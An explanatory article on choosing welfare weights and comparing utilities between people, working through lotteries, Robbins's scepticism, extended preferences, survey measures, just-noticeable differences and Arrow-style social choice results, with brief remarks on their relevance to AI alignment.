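# Choosing welfare weights and comparing utilities between people, in social choice and AI alignment

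## What are welfare weights, and why do utilities lack a common scale?

A welfare weight is the number a decision-maker multiplies a person's utility by before adding up gains and losses across a group. Governments use such weights, explicitly or implicitly, when they trade off a tax cut for one household against a benefit for another. In public economics, the weight often applies to money instead of utility. If a poor household has a weight of 2 and a rich one has a weight of 1, then $100 paid to the poor household counts as much as $200 paid to the rich one.

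Choosing welfare weights and comparing utilities between people are problems in social choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies how a group can reach one decision when its members want different things. They have also become problems in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, because a single system often acts for many people who disagree. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group, using information about its members' utilities or preferences. A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, and the agent can be a lawyer, a civil servant or a piece of software.

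Different people's utilities have no common unit, because decision theorists construct each person's utility function from that person's preferences alone, and those preferences do not fix a unit. If there were a common unit, choosing weights would be a purely ethical matter. Utility in this sense also differs from welfare, which is how well a person's life goes. Someone may prefer that a distant forest survive long after her death, but this preference does not settle whether the forest's survival would make her own life go better.

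### Building a utility function from gambles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller ranking three holidays, who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Any three numbers that rise from Amsterdam through Bangkok to Cardiff, such as 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 900, form an ordinal utility function for her. Ordinal utilities record only a ranking, so averaging them is meaningless. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If 5 is the highest number assigned to any outcome, replacing it with 10 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same but raises the second lottery's average to 5, above the first's.

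A cardinal utility function also records the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, such as whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these gaps by offering people gambles.

1. Give the worst outcome, Amsterdam, the number 0 and the best, Cardiff, the number 1.
2. Offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise.
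3. Vary p until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose this happens at p = 3/4.
4. Give Bangkok the expected utility of that lottery, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The same procedure works for any other outcome between the two extremes. If p had been low, she would have valued Bangkok the same as a gamble with a small chance of Cardiff and a large chance of Amsterdam, so she would have considered Bangkok little better than Amsterdam.

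Step 4 assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that a person can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. Continuity requires that for any outcome she ranks between two others, she likes some lottery over those two exactly as much as that outcome. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses her preference between them. They proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if she ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

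People sometimes break these conditions. In the best-known case, from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. With u for utility, the first preference requires 0.34·u(2,400) to exceed 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function of the required kind fits both choices, so people who choose this way have none to put a weight on. Whether they are irrational or independence is too strong a condition remains in dispute.

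For people who do meet the conditions, only the relative positions of outcomes in the utility function are fixed. The numbers 0 and 1 in step 1 were a free choice. If the traveller's questioner had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up the scale. Each new number is four times the old one, plus one.

In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. The probabilities in a lottery add up to one, so the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Because a is positive, this leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Other transformations do not have this property. Squaring the traveller's numbers, for example, would give Bangkok 9/16, which would wrongly imply that she is indifferent between Bangkok and a 9/16 chance of Cardiff.

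Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, by a stretch and a shift, but a physicist can work out the conversion by putting both thermometers in the same melting ice and then in the same boiling water. Gambles provide no such shared fixed points for two people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people whose preferences are identical, down to the 3/4 lottery. For one of them, the three holidays might range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other, from bad to quite bad. Because both would make the same choices in every gamble, their choices cannot show which of them would gain more from going to Cardiff.

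### Ann, Ben and the missing number

Suppose two such people, Ann and Ben, must together choose one of three plans, P, Q or R. Ann likes P best and R least, and is indifferent between Q for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of P and a 40% chance of R. Ben's ranking is the reverse, and he is indifferent between Q for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of R and a 25% chance of P. Scoring Ann from 0 to 10 and Ben from 0 to 4 gives P = (10, 0), Q = (6, 3) and R = (0, 4), with Ann's number first.

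The numbers add up to 10 for P, 9 for Q and 4 for R, so P wins. But the top of Ben's scale was arbitrary. If we multiply all his numbers by some positive k, he still ranks R over Q over P, and Q still lies three quarters of the way from P to R, so he accepts and refuses the same gambles as before. The totals become 10 for P, 6 + 3k for Q and 4k for R.

| Plan | Ann | Ben | Total, k = 1 | Total, k = 2 | Total, k = 10 |
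|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 9 | **12** | 36 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | **40** |

P has the highest total when 10 exceeds 6 + 3k, which means k is below 4/3. Q has the highest total when k is between 4/3 and 6, and R does when k is above 6. Which plan has the highest total therefore depends on k, and no fact about Ann's or Ben's preferences determines the right k.

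Shifting Ben's scale by adding 100 to each of his numbers doesn't change the order of the three totals, because it adds 100 to all of them. When we sum utilities over a fixed group of people, only the stretch of each person's scale affects the ranking, because it depends on how much each person gains or loses between options. Rules that compare how well off people are, such as ranking options by how well off the worst-off person is, also depend on the shift.

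Unanimous preferences can settle some choices without a value for k. The Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires the group to rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it. (A stronger version also requires this when some people prefer the option and the rest are indifferent.) Ann and Ben disagree about every pair among P, Q and R, so the condition doesn't rank those three. It can still rank some gambles. Tossing a coin between P and R would give Ann an expected utility of 5 and Ben 2, while Q gives them 6 and 3. Both prefer Q, so the condition requires the group to rank Q above the coin toss whatever the value of k, but this doesn't settle whether they should choose Q over P.

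The usual way to go further is a weighted sum. Each outcome gets the score

W = w(Ann) × u(Ann) + w(Ben) × u(Ben),

where the w's are positive weights, and the group picks the outcome with the highest W. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's ranking must take this form. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, since doubling both doubles every score. Giving Ben a weight of k and Ann a weight of 1 has precisely the effect of stretching Ben's scale by k and then adding without weights.

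So "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until people agree on a unit of utility. If one official gives Ann and Ben each a weight of 1 on the original numbers, P wins. If another first re-scores Ben on a scale from 0 to 8, which changes none of his preferences, and then gives each of them a weight of 1, Q wins. Both officials could truthfully report that they used equal weights. One proposal for setting the unit is a normalisation, a rule that puts everyone's utility function on a standard scale before adding.

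### Conversion, priority and authority

People use "weight" in at least three senses here, and disputes about the right weights are often hard to follow because the parties mean different things by the word.

A weight can be a conversion rate. Suppose an official believes that a gain of one point on Ben's scale improves his life as much as a gain of two points on Ann's scale improves hers. The official then multiplies Ben's numbers by 2 before adding them to Ann's, just as a bank converts pounds to dollars before adding them. This does not favour Ben. The official is making an interpersonal comparison, which is a claim that one person's utility, or gain in utility, is greater than another's. That claim could be mistaken.

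A weight can also express an ethical priority. Another official might think that a point on Ben's scale represents the same improvement as a point on Ann's, but that improving Ben's situation matters twice as much because he is worse off, is a child, or has waited longer. This official also multiplies Ben's numbers by 2, so both officials choose Q.

In a weighted sum, the two factors multiply. If c is the conversion rate from Ben's scale to Ann's, and e is the ethical priority of Ben's gains over hers, then k = c × e. A k of 2 may come from c = 2 and e = 1, from c = 1 and e = 2, or from c = 4 and e = 1/2, in which case the official thinks Ben's gains are large but discounts them heavily. Observing more of the official's choices between gambles can determine k to any precision, but not c and e separately. For example, if the official is indifferent between P and an even chance of Q or R, then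 10 must equal half of 6 + 3k plus half of 4k, so k is exactly 2.

We can distinguish the conversion rate from the priority in k by her reasons, or by how she responds to news. If she learns that Ben's gains are smaller than she thought, she should lower k to the extent that she based it on the conversion rate. If she learns instead that Ben has come into money and is no longer the worse off of the two, she should change the priority, though the conversion rate may also have to change if he now gets less out of each plan.

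Priority for the worse off can depend on a person's welfare level instead of being a fixed multiplier attached to a named person. The prioritarian rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* raises each person's welfare to a power r between 0 and 1 before adding, so a gain counts for more when it starts from a lower level. With r = 1/2, a small gain to someone at level 1 counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at level 4. If the original numbers for Ann and Ben measure welfare on one scale, their square roots add up to about 3.16 for P, 4.18 for Q and 2 for R. Q therefore has the highest total under this rule, whereas P had the highest plain sum.

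This form of priority needs more information than a weighted sum does. Adding 100 to everyone's welfare leaves every gain and every difference between Ann and Ben unchanged, but the same rule then gives about 20.49 for P and 20.44 for Q, so P wins again. A prioritarian of this kind must know where zero welfare lies as well as how to convert between people's welfare scales, and people's preferences over gambles determine neither.

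A party's authority, meaning its standing to give instructions, can also be completely unrelated to how much its welfare counts. A parent may instruct a doctor about a small child's treatment, but the doctor should attend almost entirely to the child's welfare. An estate agent takes instructions only from the seller, yet she would be wrong to hide a dangerous boiler from the buyer. Similarly, a company that deploys an AI assistant may have the right to limit it to certain tasks, but this does not mean that a benefit to the company outweighs an equal benefit to the customer using the assistant.

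Authority also tends to work differently from a multiplier. It usually covers some questions and not others, and within its scope it can be decisive. If Ann holds 60% of the votes and the majority rules, she gets P however much Ben would lose. If she instead had 60% of the weight in a sum, a large enough loss to Ben would outweigh her gain. Including authority in k would therefore misdescribe it, and would add a third possible explanation for the value of k.

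### When is someone a utility monster?

The freedom of scale is relevant to an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right choice maximises total utility. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets enormously more utility from any resource than others lose by giving it up. Maximising the total would seem to require everyone else to sacrifice everything to it.

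If utility means a number built from preferences, nobody can tell whether a utility monster exists until someone chooses a common scale, however much evidence they have. With k set at 1,000, Ben's utilities are 0, 3,000 and 4,000 against Ann's 10, 6 and 0. He looks like a monster because every decision goes his way, but he has the same preferences as at k = 1, when he lost. Without a scale, the claim "Ben gets far more utility than Ann" is neither true nor false, because it assumes a common unit that the utility functions do not contain.

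Whether Nozick's utility monster can exist depends on the scale chosen. If a normalisation sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, nobody can gain more than one unit, so the monster is impossible by definition. A scale that allows some people a much wider range than others may permit a monster, and defenders of that scale must then decide whether to accept the result or treat it as a sign that the scale is wrong. The rule for combining utilities also affects who receives resources. A rule that always favours the worst-off person would not favour a blissful monster, but it could direct large amounts of resources to someone who is deeply miserable and whom nothing much helps.

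Finding a common scale is less of a problem if utility means felt happiness, as it did for Jeremy Bentham and the early utilitarians. The intensity of a pleasure is then a feature of an experience and doesn't depend on how anyone assigns numbers to preferences. If pleasures have magnitudes that can be compared between beings, the claim that an apple gives one being a hundred times the pleasure it gives another has a definite meaning. One can then argue about whether the first being, a "utility monster", should get the apples.

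It would be harder to know that such a being was in front of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers comparisons of happiness between people harder to justify than comparisons of preference satisfaction or objective goods, because each person experiences only their own pleasures.

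## Can anyone know whether one person gains more than another?

Many economists have held that no one can know whether one person gains more than another, and they usually cite Lionel Robbins. When Robbins published *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), most English economists believed that their science favoured moving income from rich to poor. They argued from diminishing marginal utility: the more of something a person has, the less she values one more unit of it. They inferred that a pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, so taxing the rich to pay the poor raises total utility, as long as production does not suffer.

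Robbins accepted that an extra pound means less to a person as he gets richer, but rejected the inference that it means less to a rich man than to a poor one. Suppose a man on £40,000 a year and a man on £10,000 each have a utility equal to the logarithm of their income. One more pound adds about 1/40,000 to the rich man's utility and about 1/10,000 to the poor man's, which is four times as much. Multiplying the rich man's utility function by ten changes none of his preferences, and his marginal utility still diminishes, but his extra pound now adds about 10/40,000, two and a half times the poor man's gain.

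Robbins argued that observation can settle disagreements about what one person prefers, but not about which of two people gets more satisfaction. To find out whether A prefers one thing to another, we can ask him, or offer him the choice and watch. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because each may claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure their satisfaction, and neither can learn by introspection what is going on in the other's mind.

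Robbins admitted that people compare satisfactions all the time, but he thought these comparisons rested on convention. People in Western democracies assume, for tax purposes, that equal incomes give equal satisfaction to people in similar circumstances. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we could mock the visitor or call his view hateful, but could not refute him. He did not conclude that redistribution was wrong, only that its defenders should appeal to general convenience or ultimate values and stop claiming the support of science.

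### Meaningless, unknowable or a value judgement?

Robbins wrote in one place that nobody can ever verify comparisons of different people's gains, and in another that such comparisons are "essentially normative". *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) recounts that some of Robbins's successors went further and called them meaningless. Writers often treat the three charges as one, though they do not fit together well. If "Ben gained more than Ann" means nothing, there is no fact for anyone to know or fail to know. If it states a fact that nobody can discover, it is not a value judgement.

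All three have to deal with comparisons that almost everyone makes with confidence. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a donor who gives $5 to a malaria charity because he is sure he loses far less than a child gains from a mosquito net. In one of Pivato's cases, Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp. The economist Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans.

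The claim that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless is least convincing in these cases. If someone denied that Zara was better off than Juan, we would understand him and think him badly mistaken. Utility functions built only from preferences over gambles can't support such comparisons, but the comparisons can still be meaningful on other grounds. Robbins himself seems not to have called them meaningless. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment reprinted in 1997, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Even Mises Wire, an Austrian-school economics outlet that opposes using such comparisons in welfare economics, grants that he did not dismiss them as meaningless.

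Whether we can know these comparisons depends on how much proof and how much precision we ask for. Robbins wanted a test as decisive as watching A choose. By that standard, nobody knows that a friend with a broken leg is in pain, since groans and a swollen ankle are also only outward signs. Most people would take this as a reason to lower the standard. Precision is a more serious problem. Pivato concedes that if Zara and Juan lived in similar comfort, it might be impossible to say which was happier. He replies that crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. They are also enough for Ann and Ben in the previous section, where plan Q had the highest total for every k between 4/3 and 6, so an official who is sure only that one point on Ben's scale is worth between two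 and five of Ann's can choose Q.

Robbins called comparisons value judgements because different societies make them differently. This is weak evidence, because societies have also disagreed about factual questions, such as what causes disease. Values do enter earlier, when someone decides what to compare. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* puts that choice before the questions of whether a comparison has empirical meaning or is possible. Robbins was right that even a perfect measurement of total satisfaction would not show that anyone ought to increase it.

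### Feelings, satisfied preferences or a list of goods

Pivato contrasts a slave who feels happy with a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. The slave is better off if welfare consists of pleasant feelings, but the millionaire is better off if it consists of goods such as freedom, health and education, whether or not the person enjoys them. People who hold these two views disagree about what welfare is, so learning more about the slave's and the millionaire's moods or possessions would not settle their dispute.

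The choice also affects how hard the comparison is. If welfare consists of a list of objective goods, years of life and schooling are easy to compare between people, but dignity and the quality of friendships are not. An overall comparison also requires combining the items into one index, and people with different goals in life will want different indices. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work founded modern social choice theory, objected in 1973 that this replaces the problem of interpersonal comparison with one that is just as hard. If only feelings matter, the comparison is between mental states, and similar brains in similar states are at least some evidence of similar feelings.

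Satisfied preferences are the hardest gains to compare between people. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman counts a preference as satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, whether or not she feels any satisfaction. The woman in the previous section who wanted a forest to outlive her may get her wish without feeling anything. So there is no sensation to compare with anyone else's. We have only Ann's ranking of outcomes and Ben's, with no obvious way to connect them.

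### Would you rather be Ann or Ben?

One proposed way to connect the two rankings is to have people rank whole lives. An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person, with that person's tastes and character, in another. Economists also use the term "extended sympathy". If someone also has such preferences over gambles, the usual method yields a utility function that covers both people.

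Suppose an observer thinks that being Ben under plan P, his worst outcome, is exactly as good as being Ann under plan R, her worst outcome. She is also indifferent between being Ben under R, his best outcome, and a lottery with an 80% chance of being Ann under P and a 20% chance of being Ann under R. Being Ben under R is then worth 8 on Ann's scale from 0 to 10. It is worth 4 on Ben's own scale, so k is 2, and Q has the highest total.

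Greaves and Lederman argue that Ann can have preferences about being Ben, even if she cannot be Ben. They use an example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket before realising that he was the shopper with the torn sack. He stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess", which differs from believing that some shopper is making a mess. Preferences can be first-personal in the same way. Greaves and Lederman treat them as rankings of pairs, each made up of a complete way the world could be and a person in it. Ann can rank these pairs while knowing who she is, just as a patient who knows she will stay ill can prefer to be cured.

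A harder question is whose extended preferences to use, since another observer might give a different k. John Harsanyi also used extended preferences in his thought experiment about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone. He thought the question did not arise, claiming in 1977 that everyone's extended preferences are fundamentally the same. If Ann prefers a life of adventure and Ben a quiet one, something in their genes or upbringing caused the difference, and Harsanyi would include those causes in the descriptions of the lives. Ann and Ben would then both be comparing "adventure, with a taste for adventure and the history that produces it" with an equally full description of the quiet life, and Harsanyi thought psychological laws would lead them to rank the two in the same way.

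Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what produces a preference with what the preference is about. In his illustration, a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on her age t:

U = (t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e.

At any given age, dividing U by t/100 leaves her preferences unchanged, so this function represents them equally well:

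V = log c + (100/t − 1) × log e.

With 60 units of comfort, 40 of excitement and natural logarithms, U rises from about 3.85 at age 40 to 3.93 at age 60, while V falls from about 9.63 to 6.55. Someone who took U as a measure of how well off she is would conclude that ageing had helped her, but using V would lead to the opposite conclusion. Neither conclusion has any basis, because both functions describe only what she prefers at each age, not how one age compares with another. Harsanyi's psychological laws would likewise show what each person prefers, given the causes of her preferences, but would not supply a single ranking that everyone shares.

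Broome uses himself as a counterexample. He would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's tastes, because he values the chance to add to knowledge. He expects the adviser to have the opposite preference. Even when he describes the causes of both careers in full, he still ranks the two lives by his own values, which were shaped by the causes that acted on him.

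Another argument for agreement is that if you took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of you would be left, so that life would be exactly as good for you as it is for Ben. Broome accepts this, but he denies that it makes everyone's preferences coincide. Your preference for Ben's life over Ann's cannot make Ben better off than Ann. If welfare is instead something independent of preferences that well-informed people tend to prefer, they would all have to agree about which life is better. But Broome and the adviser disagree, and he doubts that either of them is ignorant or irrational.

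Greaves and Lederman add a difficulty that would remain even if there were a good way of averaging different people's extended preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer situation W to situation Z for themselves. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Ann in Z than Ben in W, and would rather be Ben in Z than Ann in W. If welfare follows each person's preferences about her own life, and also follows unanimous extended preferences, then

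Ann in W > Ann in Z > Ben in W > Ben in Z > Ann in W,

so that Ann in W is better off than herself. Nobody in the story is being inconsistent. Ann's own ranking runs from Ben in Z through Ann in W and Ann in Z to Ben in W. She merely disagrees with Ben about which situation it would be better to be Ben in.

A defender of extended preferences could forbid disagreement about ways of being Ben by requiring everyone to rank them by Ben's preferences. Greaves and Lederman see no good reason for this requirement. An academic may think so little of a banker's ambitions that she would want them frustrated if they were hers. The defender could say instead that rational people prefer whichever life is actually better. If rational people can still disagree about which of two people's lives to prefer, then neither life is better, and the two are not equally good either. One citizen who regards education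 as a curse would then be enough to rule out a comparison between a more and a less educated life. If rational people must all agree, the theory becomes circular. Greaves and Lederman liken it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as one whose beliefs about arithmetic are true.

These objections count heavily against extended preferences as a foundation for comparisons, but they leave the comparisons themselves standing.

 

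Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, also concludes that some knowledge of welfare comes from sources other than preferences. He argues that if all of it had to come from preferences, nobody could compare the welfare of two people, yet people plainly can.

### Simulation and inference

One possible way to compare people's gains is to imagine being in each person's place. Alvin Goldman's *Simulation and Interpersonal Utility* (1995) builds on the theory that we understand other people by imagining their situation and using our own minds to simulate their response. To judge how Ben feels about losing his job, Ann imagines losing it in his circumstances and attributes her emotional response to him. She can do the same for a third person and compare the two responses, since both occurred in her own mind. Goldman argued that this could give her knowledge if the process is reliable, even though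 she cannot inspect Ben's feelings to check.

The process is reliable only if Ben's mind works enough like hers. If he feels everything half as strongly, her simulation will be wrong by a factor of two, and she won't be able to tell from the simulation itself. Humans share most of their biology, so large hidden differences between them are less likely, but this reason for trusting the process is weaker for animals and AI systems.

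People also have practice at comparing somewhat different minds, because their own minds change. Pivato mentions someone who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager than she does now, and people who save because they expect their future selves to benefit more from the money. He also develops Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and John Roemer's suggestion that each person can accurately compare people who are psychologically close to her. A chain of overlapping comparisons could then link people who are very different. However, small errors could add up along the chain, and memory can mislead people even about their own past.

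Robbins's high-caste visitor could still say that all of this evidence fits his view. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, compares his position to the philosopher W. V. Quine's problem about translation. Quine argued that a linguist could record everything the speakers of an unknown language say, and when they say it, and still write several incompatible translation manuals that fit the whole record. List finds that comparisons of utility have the same problem. Even on the most generous view of what counts as evidence, more than one hypothesis about how Ann's utility compares with Ben's will fit the evidence.

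Scientists often face rival hypotheses that fit the same data, and they choose the one that leaves fewer differences unexplained. Supposing that people with similar bodies who behave alike in similar circumstances feel roughly alike leaves fewer unexplained than supposing that one caste is an exception and feels everything ten times as strongly. List argues that we can choose between such hypotheses without being arbitrary, even though the evidence alone does not settle the choice. One way is to assume a fixed connection between utility and something observable. List concludes that comparisons may then fail a strict test of empirical meaning but still be possible in principle.

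This answers the visitor better than Robbins allowed, because it gives a reason to reject the visitor's claim until he can point to a relevant difference between the castes. It helps less when people do differ in relevant ways. If Ben has chronic depression or an unusual nervous system, we no longer have grounds to assume that he and Ann react alike, and different observable signs may support different values of k.

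### What survey answers can show

The most widely used observable sign is how people rate their satisfaction with life in surveys, often from 0 to 10. Critics object that the numbers are made up, since nobody has defined a unit of satisfaction. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether these ratings predict who later leaves a job, partner or neighbourhood, or goes into hospital. Their data came from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations in all.

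People who gave lower ratings were more likely to do each of these things. A single rating predicted this behaviour better than a combined set of economic and social variables did. The relationship between ratings and behaviour was close to a straight line, so a step from 3 to 4 goes with roughly the same change in behaviour as a step from 7 to 8. This is some evidence that people space the numbers evenly.

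This makes it hard to dismiss the ratings as noise, but it does not give us the missing k, because leaving a job is a choice and choices do not determine k. The visitor's caste could give the same ratings as everyone else and leave their jobs at the same rate, whatever the value of k. To compare people using the ratings, we still have to assume that equal ratings and equal behaviour go with roughly equal feelings.

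People may also use the same scale differently. To measure this, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions, which describe or show everyone the same thing and so ought to get the same answer. The answers differed substantially, and the differences were related to demographic characteristics, so they do not simply cancel out when researchers compare groups. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses and had little effect on others.

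Correcting for how people use a rating scale can reverse a comparison of their gains, as an invented example shows. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ann rates descriptions of a miserable life and a very good one at 20 and 80. Ben rates the same descriptions at 40 and 60. The gap between the two lives is 60 points for Ann and 20 for Ben, so each of his points is worth three of hers. If a new policy raises Ann's rating of her own life by 15 points and Ben's rating of his by 10, Ann seems to have gained more. After the correction, Ben has gained 30 points on Ann's scale, twice as much as she has.

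The correction assumes that Ann and Ben see the same level of welfare in each description and differ only in the numbers they give it. If Ben gives the miserable life a 40 because he would mind it less than Ann would, the correction removes a real difference between them.

### Counting noticeable differences

Another proposal uses the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as the unit for comparing utility. A second grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, for example, is too small a change for anyone to taste. Psychologists have long measured just-noticeable differences for weights, sounds and lights. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating every just-perceivable increment of pleasure as equal, whoever has it.

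Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa gave the idea a modern form in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2019). Suppose person i prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than a threshold δᵢ, and treats smaller differences as ties. Society ranks options by a weighted sum of utilities and has a threshold of its own, δ₀. Argenziano and Gilboa then require that when a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person does. A change of Δ in person i's utility adds wᵢ × Δ to the social total, so wᵢ × Δ must exceed δ₀ exactly when Δ exceeds δᵢ. This is possible only if

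wᵢ = δ₀ / δᵢ.

Since δ₀ is the same for everyone, each person's weight is inversely proportional to her threshold. The choice of scale no longer matters. If an official doubles all of Ben's numbers, his threshold doubles too, his weight halves, and his contribution to the total stays the same.

Suppose Ann notices differences of more than 1 on her scale from 0 to 10, and Ben notices differences of more than 0.2 on his scale from 0 to 4. Ben's weight is then five times Ann's. The totals are 10 for P, 21 for Q and 20 for R, so Q wins. If Ben noticed differences of more than 0.1, his weight would be ten times Ann's, and R would win with 40 to Q's 36.

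Ben would get his favourite plan because he notices finer differences, which is an odd reason to give his interests more weight. A wine taster who trained her palate would gain a larger claim on a shared wine cellar, and someone whose senses dulled with age would lose influence over decisions that still matter to him just as much. Edgeworth was willing to accept that some people have a greater capacity for pleasure and should therefore receive more.

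The proposal meets Robbins's demand for a test, since an experimenter can measure which differences a person can detect. But this doesn't measure how much the person cares about each difference. Ann might notice only ten steps between her worst outcome and her best while Ben notices twenty, and each of her steps might matter more to her than any of his matters to him. Giving every step equal value is another interpersonal comparison, and the experiment cannot show whether it is correct.

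## What can a group decide with and without interpersonal comparisons?

A group that refuses to compare its members' gains or levels of welfare can still follow a rule, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the rule will be a bad one. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. With at least three options and a finite number of people, he asked for four things:

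1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. It meets the Pareto condition, and so respects unanimous preferences.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others want.

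Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails the first because it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three people rank the plans P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

Arrow excluded comparisons between people by using only each person's ranking of the options as input. Suppose Ann prefers P to Q and Q to R, and Ben has the opposite ranking. A rule that uses only these rankings must give the same answer whether P would leave Ben destitute or slightly annoyed.

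### Utility numbers as the input

In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed rules that take a different input, a utility function for each person, and return a ranking for the group. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider using richer information of this kind the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

Some features of utility numbers are arbitrary, so Sen required invariance, which means that a rule must give the same ranking for any two sets of numbers that carry the same information. The comparisons we think possible between people determine which changes to the numbers preserve that information.

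Independence now means that the ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities in those two. If a rule satisfies independence, handles every possible set of utility functions, and treats two options as equally good when everyone gets the same utility from both, then a single ranking of lists of utilities settles every choice. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* restates this result. It means that the rule ranks (10, 0) against (6, 3) the same way whichever plans these numbers describe. If one plan breaks a promise, that cannot count against it unless the breach changes someone's utility.

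### Comparing nothing

If we cannot compare utilities between people, we may relabel each person's numbers separately, as long as higher numbers stay higher. Among the rules that meet Arrow's other conditions, only dictatorships always give the same group ranking after such a relabelling.

Suppose Ann prefers X, which gives them (6, 3), and Ben prefers Y, which gives them (5, 5). Relabelling each person's utilities separately could turn this pair into (1,000, 3) and (5, 5). The pair carries the same information as every other pair in which Ann prefers the first option and Ben the second, so the rule must resolve all these conflicts in the same way. They can't all be ties, because if (6, 3) and (7, 4) both tied with (5, 5), they would tie with each other, although Ann and Ben both prefer (7, 4) to (6, 3). So either Ann wins every conflict or Ben does.

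With utilities built from gambles, we also know that Q lies 60% of the way from R to P for Ann, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that rules satisfying independence can't use this extra information. We can call one of Ann's utility gaps large only by comparing it with another of her gaps, which requires a third option, and under independence we can't consider a third option when we rank two. Rules that give up independence can use the information. Examples are rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over what they would get if bargaining failed.

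### Comparing levels

Suppose officials can tell who is better off than whom, but not by how much. They may know that Ben under P is worse off than Ann under Q without knowing whether a given change helps Ann more than it helps Ben. They can still relabel the numbers, but now they must apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers, because using different functions could change who ranks as better off.

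The best-known rule for this case is maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person is best off. On the original numbers, P = (10, 0), Q = (6, 3) and R = (0, 4), it picks Q. It ties P and R, because each leaves someone at 0. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on, so it ranks P above R. Sen defined leximin in connection with the work of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to the least advantaged.

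d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that very little else is possible. They required independence and the stronger Pareto condition, which also applies when some people are indifferent. They added anonymity, which means that swapping people's positions makes no difference, and separability, which means that people whom a choice doesn't affect have no influence on it. With comparisons of levels only, just two rules meet these conditions: leximin, and its mirror image leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best-off person affected. A further condition that simply excludes leximax leaves leximin.

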